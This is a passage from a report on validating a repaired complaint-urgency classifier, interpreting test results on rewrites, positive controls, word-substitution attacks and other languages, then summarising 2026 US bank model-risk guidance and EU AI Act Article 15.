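| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later complaints | Recall, urgent | at least 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
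| Fact-preserving rewrites | Flip rate | at most 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Positive controls | Labels that change as they should | at least 95% | 97% | 88% |
| Word substitutions | Confirmed attack success rate | at most 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Other languages | Recall, urgent, weakest language | at least 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Audit after deployment | Recall, urgent | at least 0.85 | 0.79 | no data yet |

A reviewer will also want the number of cases and the interval for each figure, and the share of complaints that go to staff.

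The repaired classifier catches more urgent complaints and flips less often, but it detects changed facts less reliably. The flip rate may therefore have fallen partly because the classifier ignores details. The reviewer should ask to see the controls that failed. If the classifier no longer reacts when a complaint about a broken boiler mentions a newborn baby, the organisation shouldn't use it for urgency, despite the improvements in the first two rows. If the failures involve only facts that rarely occur, the organisation could send complaints with those facts to staff.

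The rise in attack success would matter a great deal if the label were used to release payments. Here it probably matters less, since few people have a reason to disguise an urgent complaint as a routine one. But the reviewer should check which words cause the errors, in case ordinary customers use them too.

The missed emergencies in Spanish are a reason to use the classifier more narrowly. The organisation could run it only on English complaints and have people read the others until recall on those improves. Averaging the rows into a single score would hide that option, because a good result on rewrites would offset the poor one in Spanish.

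When the tests give conflicting results about how well the classifier handles real complaints, the later complaints and the audit deserve the most weight, because people actually wrote those texts. Before replacing the old classifier, the organisation can run the repaired one alongside it for a month without acting on the new labels. Staff then read a sample of the complaints that the two classifiers label differently. They also label an audit sample, which provides the figure for the last cell of the table.

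### What US bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the main US guidance on testing bank models, which dated from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A trained complaint classifier seems to fit that definition, but a fixed list of keywords doesn't.

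The agencies mention out-of-time testing as one way to test a model during development. They also describe comparing its outputs with real outcomes, monitoring it as products and customers change, and considering an adjustment or a new model when errors exceed the bank's own limits. A bank that buys its classifier should validate it even if the vendor won't disclose the code. But the agencies set no minimum recall and don't require the tests on wording.

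The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats that the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The amount of testing also depends on how much the bank's business relies on the model. The agencies define model risk by its financial consequences for the bank, so a bank might rate a complaint classifier as low risk even when its errors harm customers.

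The guidance covers a word-count model or a fine-tuned BERT that sorts complaints, but it excludes generative AI, including a large language model prompted to do the same job. This exclusion is awkward because changing the prompt or the model version can change the labels without retraining. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for generative AI, and they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

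In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks about AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening under existing frameworks, including model risk management. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements, but examiners may look at whether a bank tests its controls, can reconstruct important AI actions and can suspend a system that goes wrong. A bank that keeps its test results, prompts and model versions could more easily answer such questions.

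None of this applies to a hospital or a telephone company, which have to look to the rules of their own sector.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical pass mark, but it requires providers to state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

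Ordinary complaint sorting probably falls outside this duty, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include complaint handling as such. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its recitals give classifying incoming documents into categories as an example. That exemption matters only for systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, and it doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

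The list includes some related uses, such as systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, and certain systems that help courts or alternative dispute resolution bodies apply the law to facts. A hospital that uses complaint text to prioritise emergency patients, or an ombudsman whose model helps decide binding remedies, should get legal advice before treating its classifier as a simple sorting tool. It should also check the current list and the date the duty starts to apply, because EU lawmakers can amend both.
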